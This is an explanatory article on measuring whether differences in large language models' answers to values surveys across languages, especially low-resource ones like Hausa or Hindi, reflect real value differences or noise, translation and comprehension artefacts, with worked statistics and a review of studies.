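# Telling noise from real value differences when language models answer surveys in low-resource languages

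## Why random answers can look like different values

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers give such models questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people, often in several languages, and treat the answers as evidence of the moral and political positions a model expresses. The answers often differ between languages, which is commonly taken to mean that the values differ too, for example that they are stricter in Arabic than in English. But a model can also misread a question or answer without regard to its content, and this seems more likely in a language it has seen little of. Its average answers in that language will then differ from its English ones even if no value has changed.

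A language shift is the difference between a model's answers to the same item in two languages, whatever its cause, and that cause is hard to find.

### The survey and its items

Much of this research uses questions from the World Values Survey, which Ronald Inglehart and his team at the University of Michigan started in 1981 and which has reached more than 120 societies. National teams interview a representative sample of adults, mostly face to face, and aim for an effective sample of at least 1,200 in countries with more than two million people. They translate a master questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. *WorldValuesBench* (2024), a dataset for testing models, reports that this wave had 94,728 participants and 290 questions.

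One block of the World Values Survey asks respondents to rate nineteen actions, including cheating on taxes, divorce, abortion and the death penalty, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Other items offer four degrees of agreement or a choice between two statements. The scales do not all run in the same direction, so "very important" is 1 for family but 10 for God. Interviewers must read each question exactly as written and may not explain it. They record "don't know" only if the respondent volunteers it.

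Populations do differ on these items. Asked about violence against other people, 85.2% of German respondents chose "never justifiable", according to the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue page *World Values Survey* (2023). In Malaysia, 39.6% did, and the other answers were spread over the rest of the scale (IHSN, *World Values Survey*, 2024). The mean answer, calculated from unweighted counts, was about 1.3 in Germany and about 3.3 in Malaysia.

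### Putting an item to a model

When a model answers a survey, a written prompt takes the interviewer's place. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, used a simple prompt that contained the question in the language under study, the scale with the meaning of its endpoints, and an instruction to answer as a citizen of a named country would. They averaged the answers from three runs and counted an error if that average differed from the human respondents' mean by half that mean or more.

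Other teams build and score the task differently. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024) turned the questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), AlKhamissi and colleagues worked in Arabic and English and gave the model a real respondent's region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. They wrote four paraphrases of each question, drew five answers to each paraphrase and kept the majority answer. Their strict score counts exact matches with the respondent's answer, and their lenient score gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

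In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked the model, in eight languages including Chinese and German, to state a percentage for every option. They then measured how far those percentages were from the human ones. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) uses a coarser method, taking the share of answers on the "for" side of the scale's midpoint.

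In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave models the survey in three languages and varied the setup, including whether the model reasons before answering and how the software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. He found that these choices can make a model look either closer to people or further from them than it is.

### What counts as low-resource

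A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to train on. There is no agreed cutoff, but Kazemi and colleagues set it at 0.1% of the world's websites, a share that only 38 of more than 7,000 languages exceed. By that cutoff, Hindi, Burmese, Swahili, Filipino, Tajik, Amharic, Hausa and Shona are low-resource, while Greek and Serbian are not.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Hindi has about 350 million native speakers and 0.04% of websites, while Serbian has 12 million and 0.2%. The low-resource category is also very wide. Hindi's share of websites is still 400 times that of Hausa or Shona, so a finding about "low-resource languages" means little unless you know which languages the researchers tested. An older scheme by Joshi and colleagues, which Kazemi and colleagues mention, sorts languages into six classes by the amount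 of labelled and unlabelled text.

### Five causes of a language shift

Sampling noise is the variation between a model's answers when it gets the identical prompt again. It arises because the software usually picks each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Test-retest consistency is how closely answers agree when someone asks the same question again under the same conditions. Sampling noise can be very small. *GYROval* (2026) gave eleven models identical items in translation and found a median difference of 0.000 between sets of repeated runs, with a maximum of 0.0013. The shifts between languages were clearly larger, so sampling noise cannot explain them.

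Wording sensitivity is how much a model's answers vary when a researcher rephrases, reorders or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) changed only the tone of their English instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative. This moved Mistral-7B 2.41 units on a standard map of cultures, about the distance between some real countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B only 0.11 units. Questionnaires may be especially sensitive to wording. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), scores varied by 9.3% relative to their mean across five wordings of a values questionnaire, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios.

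Wording effects vary randomly across many wordings, but any single wording shifts the answers the same way every time. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of the answer options, mean answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, consistently in favour of options later in the list. A translation is always also a new wording, so a comparison between languages includes some of this effect. The baseline for judging a difference between languages is therefore a same-language control, which compares two wordings in one language.

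A translation error recurs every time the question is asked, because the faulty wording stays the same. Official questionnaires contain such errors too. One English item reads "When a mother works for pay, the children suffer", but native speakers who checked translations for Kazemi and colleagues reported that the Vietnamese version describes the mother as spending too much time working, which is easier to agree with. The Hausa version of another item used a word for terrorism in place of "crime". Kazemi and colleagues kept such items because the human respondents had answered the faulty version, so a corrected one would no longer match their data.

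A model may also misunderstand a question that has been translated well. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately recent models judge values in languages including English, Thai and Urdu. With short instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26.36 percentage points between its best and worst language; for Claude Opus 4.6 the gap stayed under 12. A model that misunderstands a question may guess, which makes its answers random, or it may make the same mistake every time. For example, a model that reads a ten-point scale backwards will answer 3 whenever it means 8. Researchers can detect such failures with a comprehension check, a question with a known answer that tests whether the model understands the survey's language and format.

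The last possibility is genuine divergence, a real change in the values expressed. This is a language shift that persists through repetition, rewording, retranslation and comprehension checks. Whether it must also match the answers of human speakers of the language is disputed. A systematic artefact is also a repeatable language shift, but it comes from translation, misunderstanding or answering habits. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls statistical artefacts that pass for psychological traits "measurement phantoms". Repetition alone cannot expose a systematic artefact, because it recurs just as a real value difference would.

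Survey researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Measurement invariance means that an instrument measures the same thing on the same scale in every group or language. Without it, a difference between two averages may come from the instrument. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, none of which is low-resource by the 0.1% threshold. They explain that when each language has only one machine translation, the effect of the language can't be separated from the effect of the translation. They also do not interpret the shifts they find as preferences that change with the language.

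### A model that guesses on 40% of draws

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10, and a model's answers average 8.0 in English. The model holds the same view in a second language, so its answers there also average 8.0 when they depend on the question. But 40% of the time, it picks a number from 1 to 10 with equal probability. That 40% is the model's guessing share, the fraction of answers it gives regardless of the question. In practice, researchers have to estimate this share, for instance from comprehension checks.

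Uniform guesses on this scale average 5.5, so the observed mean is

0.6 × 8.0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 4.8 + 2.2 = 7.0

The model looks one point more conservative in the second language although its view has not changed. Now take an item with an English mean of 3.0:

0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 1.8 + 2.2 = 4.0

Here the same model looks one point more permissive than it does in English. In general, if a share *g* of the answers are guesses and an item's English mean is *v*, the mean shifts by *g* × (5.5 − *v*). Guessing therefore moves means towards 5.5, the centre of the scale, with the largest shifts for the most extreme items and none for an item already at 5.5.

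On the question about the importance of God, where 10 is the religious end, a fall from 8.0 to 7.0 would look like secularisation. So guessing could make a model appear both stricter about divorce and less devout, and a researcher might be tempted to explain this by the culture of the language's speakers.

Asking the question more times does not help, because random guesses shift the average by a repeatable amount. Suppose the answers that are not guesses are all exactly 8. Single answers then have a standard deviation of about 2.2. With ten draws, the standard error of the mean is about 0.7, so a one-point shift could be due to chance. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 0.07, and the same shift is highly significant.

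How visible the pull is depends on the scoring rule. A majority vote over five draws, which AlKhamissi and colleagues use, would return 8 nearly nine times in ten and mostly hide the guessing. If the score were instead the share of answers on the "for" side, it would drop from 100% to 80%.

Guessing also distorts comparisons with people. On the agreement measure that Liu and colleagues use, where 1 is a perfect match, a model that only guessed on the violence item would score about 0.75 with Malaysians and 0.54 with Germans. It would look more Malaysian than German only because Malaysian answers are more spread out. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this pattern when they asked 43 models US census questions in English. Each model appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform.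 The pattern also held on opinion surveys, including World Values Survey items.

Kazemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher in the lowest-resource languages than in the highest-resource ones. This result has the same ambiguity. Poorer knowledge of those societies would produce this pattern, but so would a higher share of guesses in languages with less text.

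### Stable answers with no values in them

Consistent answers can also be meaningless. A model that answers 5 to every item in a language it cannot read has perfect test-retest consistency and no sampling noise. Compared with an English mean of 8.0, its answers shift by three points. This shift is larger and cleaner than the guessing model's, but it reflects nothing about the model's values. A model that always picks the first option does even worse. It rates nothing as justifiable, which looks strict, but also rates God as not at all important.

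Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all the models they tested favored the option labeled "A", the smaller ones most strongly. When they averaged over shuffled orders of the options, the answers of models without instruction training were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. A model that always picks "A" gives the same answer every time while the order is fixed, but its answers become random once the options are shuffled. The models tested were from the GPT-2 to GPT-4 era and answered in English, so the figures can't be used to estimate how a current model behaves in Hausa.

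Two separate facts therefore matter: whether the answers are stable, and whether the model understood the question.

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The answer depends on the question as worded. A language shift may be genuine divergence, if it also survives rewording and retranslation. | The answer reflects a habit or a consistent misreading. A language shift is a systematic artefact, and nothing follows about values. |
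| Unstable | The model has no firm position, or the wording sways it. A mean over many draws and wordings can support a comparison if the shift exceeds the noise. | The model is guessing. The mean drifts towards the centre of the scale, and nothing follows about values, however many draws there are. |

Repetition helps place a model in a row and comprehension checks help place it in a column, but neither boundary is sharp. A model can understand a question 60% of the time, as in the example, and a full analysis has to estimate that share together with the effects of wording and translation. The row can also depend on whether the prompt is repeated exactly or reworded. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at settings that remove chance, and it gave the same answer to each repeated prompt on all ten of their items. But on the item about whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 rewordings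 produced an answer other than the model's most common one.

Refusals don't fit any of the four cells. Llama3.1-8B refused to answer the items on homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, so Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its noise on those items as undefined. If they had recorded it as zero, the model would have counted as perfectly stable on questions it never answered.

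## Values surveys run across many languages

The first studies to compare models' survey answers across languages used models that could only fill in a blank, and later ones used chat models. Most of the languages tested are well-resourced. The few results for low-resource languages mostly measure how far a model's answers are from those of people in one country. That distance depends on both the model's command of the language and its knowledge of the country, and sometimes also on how the researchers calculate it.

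### Filling blanks in 13 languages

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) describe *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* as the first study to measure cultural values in pre-trained language models. They tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which are masked language models that learn by predicting hidden words in a sentence and cannot hold a conversation. They used 13 languages, each matched to one country: Romanian, Greek, Urdu, Farsi, Tagalog, Indonesian, German, Malay, Bengali, Serbian, Turkish, Vietnamese and Korean. They did not classify languages as low- or high-resource, but they required each to have at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Tagalog had about 43,000 and German about 2.7 million.

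The questions came from the World Values Survey and from Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a set of 24 questions that grew out of surveys of IBM employees. The module gives each country a score on six dimensions, such as individualism. Arora and colleagues rewrote each question as a sentence with a gap, for example "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", where the missing word is "important" or "unimportant". The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words:

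score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

This calculation gives the same result every time, so it has no sampling noise and does not need repeated draws. But the score depends heavily on the two answer words. If the translation of "unimportant" is a rarer word in Bengali than in German, the Bengali score may be higher for a reason unrelated to values. The team used machine translation for both the sentences and the answer words. They warned that machine translation performs poorly in low-resource languages, but judged its quality to be high for sentences this simple.

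The scores differed between languages but matched the human surveys only weakly. Some look like failures of the method. XLM-R's individualism score was exactly 0.00 in Malay and Indonesian, and its Malay score for "masculinity", another of Hofstede's dimensions, was also 0.00. Hofstede's formulas subtract some questions' scores from others, so a zero can arise if the model scores all the questions alike, which seems more likely than a real finding about Malaysia.

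### Error rates and the number of websites

Kazemi and colleagues put 94 items from official questionnaires to GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o for each of 21 country-language pairs, eight of them in low-resource languages. They averaged three answers to each item but did not report how much those answers varied. Their error rate for a language is the share of items on which the model's average differed from the human mean by at least half of that mean.

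The team then compared the error rates with the logarithm of the number of websites in each language, which accounted for 44% of the variance in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's. The models' answers deviated most from the human ones in Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, where the questions were in Hausa, Shona, Amharic and Tajik. Error rates in Swahili and Hindi were lower than the number of websites predicted, and the team suggests that this is because English is widespread in Kenya and India.

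GPT-4o narrowed the gap between low- and high-resource languages by about 10 percentage points compared with GPT-4-turbo, partly by improving in low-resource languages and partly by making more errors in high-resource ones, particularly American English.

The correlation warrants caution because it rests on 21 data points and gets weaker without English, Spanish and Portuguese, which people speak in many countries. The team also left out Mandarin, which had more errors in an earlier version of the analysis than its number of websites predicted. Their reasons included missing questions, spam in GPT-4o's Chinese training data and censorship, but leaving out an outlier also tends to make a correlation stronger. The analysis did not control for national income or cultural similarity to wealthy countries, either of which could produce the same pattern.

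A more basic problem is that the study used only one language per country. GPT-4o answered for Nigeria in Hausa and never in English, so a high error rate could mean either that it reads Hausa badly or that it knows little about Nigerian opinion. The paper's example prompt also surrounds a Swahili question with English instructions that name the country and the scale. If the real prompts had this form, a model that couldn't read the question could still have produced a plausible number for a Kenyan.

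Low-resource languages had clearly higher error rates on questions about security, ethical values, and political culture. But the security items include a question about how often robberies happen in the respondent's neighbourhood. A model that gets this wrong is mistaken about living conditions, so its answer is weak evidence about values.

### How the error measure treats guessing

The threshold for an error is half the human mean, so the tolerance grows as the mean rises. On a ten-point scale, a miss of one point counts as an error where people average 2, but a miss must reach four points to count where they average 8. A model that answers 5 is therefore counted as wrong for a country that averages 3 and right for a country that averages 7, although it misses both by two points.

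Random answers average 5.5 in the long run, which is 175% away from a human mean of 2 but only 31% away from a human mean of 8. With unlimited runs, guessing would count as an error only where the human mean is about 3.7 or less. With three runs, the average varies by chance, so some errors also appear where the human mean is higher. The probabilities below are for a model that picks a number from 1 to 10 at random on each of three runs.

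| Human mean | Distance of 5.5 from the human mean, as a share of that mean | Chance that three averaged guesses count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 175% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 72% |
| 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| 8 | 31% | 22% |

A model that ignores every question would therefore score very badly on the first item and fairly well on the last two. The result also depends on which end of the scale has the low numbers. If the survey numbered the first item in the opposite direction, the human mean of 2 would become 9, and the chance of an error would fall from 94.5% to 28%, although neither the people nor the model had changed. Short scales that start at zero have a similar problem. If people average 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2, a model that answers 1 is off by 150%.

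The way errors are measured could create part of the link between error rates and language resources. Suppose people in the countries with low-resource languages choose lower numbers on average, for instance when they rate how justifiable divorce or abortion is. A model that missed every country's mean by the same number of points would then have a higher measured error rate in those countries. Kazemi and colleagues found almost no relationship between error rates and how much people disagreed with each other, but the relevant check here would be whether error rates depend on the human mean.

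They also tried other thresholds and found that the link with resources was strongest at around 60%, but changing the percentage doesn't remove the asymmetry. Their earlier version, which converted all items to a ten-point scale and allowed a fixed miss of three points, treated both ends alike. They dropped it because the error rate then depended on the type of scale. A simple alternative is to divide the gap by the length of the scale and report the average, with no threshold. The fivefold difference between the lowest- and highest-resource languages may well remain under this measure, but the published error rates are not enough to tell.

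### Separating the language from the country

To separate the effect of language from that of country, researchers need to ask about the same country in more than one language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did this with ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 39 items from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's 24 questions. The languages were Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, Dutch, English, Farsi, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Turkish, of which only Hindi is low-resource by the 0.1% cutoff.

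Each question came in four versions. One was in the local language with no framing, one asked the model to answer as a human, and one asked it to answer as a person from the relevant country. The fourth also named the country but was in English. The team used official translations where they existed and had first-language speakers correct machine translations of the rest. They ran every version 12 times, twice at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1, and collected 332,640 answers in total.

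With so many runs, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn could estimate how much a model's answers to the same question varied. On average, 87.2% of a model's answers to a question matched its most common answer, ranging from 76.3% for Llama 3.1 to 93.7% for Gemini. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.10. Consistency was almost the same across prompt languages, though slightly higher in Dutch and English.

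When the prompt asked for a general human perspective and only the language changed, the coefficient of variation between languages averaged 0.16 on the World Values Survey items. This compares averages over up to 12 runs, and chance alone should make such averages vary by only about 0.03 (0.10 divided by the square root of 12). The estimate is rough because the runs did not all use the same settings. Still, sampling noise can explain only a small part of the language shifts, which leaves the other four causes to explain the rest.

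The coefficient of variation also divides by the mean, so it has the same weakness as the percentage error. On the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable, the coefficient was 0.59 between the human populations and 0.10 between the models' answers in different languages. Models seem to vary less on this item, but they also chose high numbers, which makes the coefficient smaller. For example, a standard deviation of 1 gives a coefficient of 0.33 when the mean is 3 and 0.125 when it is 8.

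Missing answers can also create apparent differences between languages. Without framing, GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to 100% of prompts in Hindi but only 38% in Russian, and GPT-4 gave them to 91% in English but only 36% in Farsi. Comparing averages across languages therefore partly means comparing different sets of answers. Without framing, the models also switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important, and at other times rated it as not at all important because an AI doesn't need it. The team excluded the unframed prompts from the rest of the analysis for this reason.

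All ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics. Guesses would also average out near the middle of the scale, but the models repeated the same answer nearly nine times in ten, so guessing can't be the main explanation. The models may hold moderate positions, or they may habitually choose the middle option.

Naming a country in an English prompt brought answers closer to those of its people than switching to the local language did, and doing both brought no further gain. So models may contain information about a country that English prompts elicit more readily. If this also holds for Nigeria, asking in English would eliminate some of the errors GPT-4o makes in Hausa. Neither study tested this.

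Kharchenko and colleagues (2024) asked five models for advice on situations based on Hofstede's dimensions, using prompts machine-translated into 35 languages. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, prompting in different languages produced significant correlations with human scores only for GPT-4o on individualism in high-resource languages. The lack of a significant correlation in the other languages could mean that the model expressed the wrong values or that noise hid the right ones.

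### Newer models in well-resourced languages

Liu and colleagues included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both more recent than any model in the studies above. They used 144 items from the World Values Survey in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese. All eight languages are well above the 0.1% cutoff. They took the items from the official questionnaires, translated the instructions with GPT-4 and checked those translations by hand. They considered only countries that had run the survey in a single language, and only languages that the models supported.

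Switching from English to the local language brought the models' answers closer to those of the country's people in over 82% of 240 comparisons, but the gains were small. Without other framing, the average match rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For GPT-5, the German figure fell slightly, from 0.883 to 0.880. These results seem to conflict with Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, who found little benefit from the local language once the prompt named the country. The two teams used different items, models and scoring, so it's hard to say which of these explains the disagreement.

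Liu and colleagues also tested how sensitive their results were to the prompt by shuffling the answer options and changing the examples. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher, so the model still matched the same countries well. But a correlation stays the same if every country's score rises or falls by the same amount, so it can't rule out that a change of wording shifts scores by 0.02, about the size of the gain from switching languages.

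The team also compared the models' answers with those from the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the survey, using 75 English items that appeared in all three. Among countries that the models already represented comparatively well, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to the answers from the seventh and most recent wave. The choice of survey year can therefore also change the distance between a model and a population, even when the model and language stay the same.

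*AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 777 questions from psychological questionnaires, which cover personality and interests as well as values. It used English, Chinese, French, Russian, German, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese. None of these languages is low-resource by the same cutoff. Microsoft's translation service translated the questions from English, and two researchers checked a sample of the translations.

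The questions form 112 subcategories, and in 43 of them, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2%. These percentages are shares of the highest possible score, so they avoid the asymmetry in Kazemi and colleagues' error measure. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a scale that measures how much people's self-worth depends on God's love. Japanese and Chinese scores were about 9% higher on one dimension of perfectionism, and Russian scores were about 8% higher on extraversion.

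Xie and colleagues set the temperature to zero and averaged five runs, but they did not report how much the runs differed, so the smaller differences between languages are hard to judge. They compared seven languages with English on 112 subcategories, and among those 784 comparisons, some differences will be large by chance or because of a poor translation. A difference of 20% is much less likely to be due to chance, but it could still come from the translation.

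### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Suppose Hausa speakers in Nigeria average 2 when rating how justifiable divorce is, and a model answering in Hausa averages 5. Any of several causes could produce this three-point gap. The model may be guessing. It may have understood the question but answered with views it learned from American text. It may be able to reproduce Nigerian opinion accurately but have misread the instruction to answer as a Nigerian. Or the Hausa questionnaire may use a milder word than the English one, and the human respondents understood that word in context while the model did not.

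Asking the same question about Nigerians in English can help identify the cause of the gap, which a better error measure would not do. If the gap shrinks, the problem is either the Hausa translation or how the model processes it. If the gap stays, it becomes more likely that the model lacks knowledge about Nigeria.

Some of the gap between models' answers and people's appears even when the questions are in English. Liu and colleagues first questioned the models only in English, without asking them to answer for any country, and compared their answers with those of people in 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1's match was 0.897 with the United States but 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. Poor Burmese or Arabic can't have caused the lower matches, since the model was given neither language. A researcher who had asked the questions in Burmese and found the same low match with Myanmar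 could easily have blamed the language.

Comparing two languages directly removes the human data from the calculation, but the five causes of a language shift remain. The Arabic result on God's love, for example, fits what many people would expect of text from largely Muslim societies. Arabic scores were also 6.7% higher on an interest in religious activities, which gives some support to a real difference. But a model that agrees more readily in Arabic would also score higher on both. A researcher could test for this by adding statements that a religious person would reject. A model that gives more religious answers should disagree with these statements, while one that tends to agree with any statement would accept them too.

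### Which low-resource languages researchers have surveyed

| Study | Low-resource languages | Answers per item | Translation | Estimate of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Tagalog; also Urdu, Bengali and Malay, which Kazemi and colleagues did not classify | One calculated score | Machine translation, with a quality check | No sampling involved |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Hindi, Burmese, Swahili, Filipino, Tajik, Amharic, Hausa, Shona | 3, averaged | Official questionnaires, compared with the English by native speakers | None |
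| Bulté and Rigouts Terryn | Hindi | 12 | Official where available, otherwise machine translation corrected by first-language speakers | 87.2% agreement with the most common answer |
| Liu and colleagues | None | A percentage for every option | Official items, with instructions translated by GPT-4 | Correlations after changes to the prompt |
| Xie and colleagues | None | 5, averaged | Machine translation, with a sample checked | None |

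All the answers in Burmese, Tajik and the four African languages in the table come from GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now more than two years old. Among South Asian languages, only Hindi has results from several chat models. The Urdu and Bengali results come from masked models that nobody would use for a survey today. Only one estimate of run-to-run variation covers any low-resource language, and it includes Hindi, by far the best-resourced of the eight that Kazemi and colleagues tested.

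No Indigenous language of the Americas appears in any of the five studies. Kazemi and colleagues didn't test Guarani, although their work was partly inspired by people in Paraguay who told them that AI models don't understand Paraguayan values because the models don't speak Guarani.

One reason for such gaps is how researchers choose languages. A language below the World Values Survey's 15% threshold may have no official questionnaire and no human average to compare with, so a researcher would have to pay for both a translation and interviews. Kazemi and colleagues also needed at least 175 respondents who had answered in the language, Arora and colleagues required 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and Liu and colleagues required that the models support the language. These rules make sense for getting meaningful answers, but they exclude the languages in which a model is most likely to guess.

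## Asking the same question again

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn put each question to each model 12 times, so they could tell that sampling noise explained little of the language shift they found. Most of the other surveys report no estimate of sampling noise. Researchers can estimate it with a test-retest design, in which they send the identical prompt several times in each language and measure how much the answers vary. This is the simplest of the controls, but it addresses only one of the five causes of a language shift.

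### How to repeat a question

Each repeat has to be a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answers and copy them. The repeats also need independent seeds, the numbers from which the software generates its random choices, because two repeats with the same seed may return the same text. Software that stores answers to save money can also make the model look perfectly consistent, by returning the stored answer to a repeated prompt. Lin also asks researchers to record the model version, the settings and the date, since providers sometimes update a model without notice, and answers from before and after an update come from two different models.

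In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used this design to audit models that answer a Lithuanian questionnaire about work. Its 68 items cover job performance, engagement and attitudes to workplace change, not moral or political values or facts. The researchers describe Lithuanian as low-resource and mention that it has fewer than three million native speakers, but don't give its share of websites. Each model received profiles of real employees, including details such as age, role and education, and answered as each person. For the test-retest part, the researchers repeated the questionnaire 20 times for 30 profiles, with a new seed for every call.

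They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which in its simplest form is

ICC = variance between respondents / (variance between respondents + variance between repeats)

If the variance between simulated employees is 0.9 and the repeats add 0.1, the ICC is 0.90. Among the 31 models with repeats, the ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. A published figure for people who take such a survey twice is 0.78, and 23 of the models matched or exceeded it. The smaller versions of GPT-5.4 scored much lower (0.67 for mini and 0.56 for nano), so a noise estimate from one model can't be used for another, even from the same company.

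An ICC can also be low because the simulated respondents are too alike. On the performance items, the standard deviation of the typical model's answers was 0.55 times that of people's. Halving the standard deviation between respondents in the example above would cut the variance from 0.9 to 0.225 and lower the ICC from 0.90 to 0.69, even with the same amount of noise.

Most values surveys give the model no profiles, so there are no respondents to compare. Items can replace respondents in the ICC, which then measures whether a model rates the same items highly from one run to the next. If a model answers 5 to every item, both variances are zero and the ICC is undefined.

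### Why temperature 0 does not replace repetition

Many researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the software choose the most probable word every time, and then ask each question once. This removes most of the variation from the data, but the model's uncertainty remains. Suppose a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 51% and the answer 7 a probability of 49% in English, and the reverse in Swahili. At temperature 0 it always answers 4 in English and 7 in Swahili, a gap of three points. If the software samples from these probabilities, the answers average 5.47 in English and 5.53 in Swahili.

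Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, give two factual examples. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, which has a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. The correct year is 1992. At temperature 0 the model always answered 1986, while at the default temperature its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. For the draining of Lake Fucino, which the reference answer dates to 1878, the model always gave 1870 at temperature 0 and averaged 1875 at temperature 1. In both examples the temperature 0 answer was further from the correct year than the average at the higher temperature, though two examples are too few to establish a general pattern.

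Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Piratla and colleagues mention rounding errors in the hardware and variation in which parts of a model process a prompt as causes. The setting is also not always available, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran Claude Opus 4.7 and the GPT-5 family at their default temperatures.

Reading the model's probability for each answer directly would remove the need to ask the question repeatedly, but the leading commercial models don't provide them. Probabilities are also hard to compare across languages because the tokenizer splits words differently in each one. Repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature is the practical substitute.

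### How noise widens the gap between two averages

Suppose a researcher draws n_A answers in language A and n_B answers in language B, all independently, and compares the two means. The expected squared gap is

E[(mean_A − mean_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

Here μ_A and μ_B are the averages that unlimited draws would give, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of single answers. The last two terms can't be negative, so noise makes two languages look further apart on average.

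Suppose single answers to a ten-point item have a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of 2.24, close to the earlier example of a model that guesses on 40% of draws. With three draws, the number Kazemi and colleagues used, the mean has a standard error of 2.24 / √3 = 1.29 scale points. If both languages are this noisy and have the same long-run average, the expected squared gap between their means is 5/3 + 5/3 = 3.33. The typical gap is the square root of this, about 1.8 points.

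| Draws per language | Standard error of one mean | Typical gap when there is no true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Noise may also differ between languages. Suppose the variance of the answers is 0.2 in English and German but 5 in Hausa, and all three languages have the same long-run average. With three draws per language, the typical gap is 0.37 points between English and German and 1.32 points between English and Hausa. If a researcher ranked the languages by their distance from English, Hausa would probably rank as more distant than German only because its answers are noisier.

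The remedy is to estimate the two noise terms from the repeats and subtract them from the squared gap. The result for a single item is very uncertain and may be negative, so it is better to average over many items before taking the square root. The corrected gap still includes the shift towards the centre of the scale that guessing causes.

The correction hardly matters in the Lithuanian audit. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the models the same 30 profiles with the questionnaire in Lithuanian and in English. The item means differed by 0.26 points on average, on scales of five or seven points, while two repeats of the test-retest panel differed by 0.05. If English answers are about as noisy as Lithuanian ones, subtracting the square of 0.05 from the square of 0.26 and taking the square root gives a corrected difference of about 0.255. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the shift, although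 translation and wording could.

The shift was smallest for GPT-5.4 mini, at 0.13 points, and largest for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, at 0.80. GPT-5.4 mini was also one of the least consistent models, so a noisy model does not necessarily have a large language shift.

### How noise weakens correlations

Researchers often correlate a model's item scores in one language with its scores in another to see whether it ranks the issues in the same order. Noise pulls this correlation towards zero, because a chance rise in one language has no counterpart in the other. The standard correction for unreliability is

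corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability_A × reliability_B)

Reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that is not noise. The correlation between two independent runs in the same language estimates it. Suppose the observed correlation between English and a second language is 0.60, and the reliabilities are 0.95 in English and 0.50 in the second language. Correcting for noise gives a correlation of 0.60 / √(0.95 × 0.50), or about 0.87. Most of the apparent difference in how the model ranks the issues in the two languages is therefore noise.

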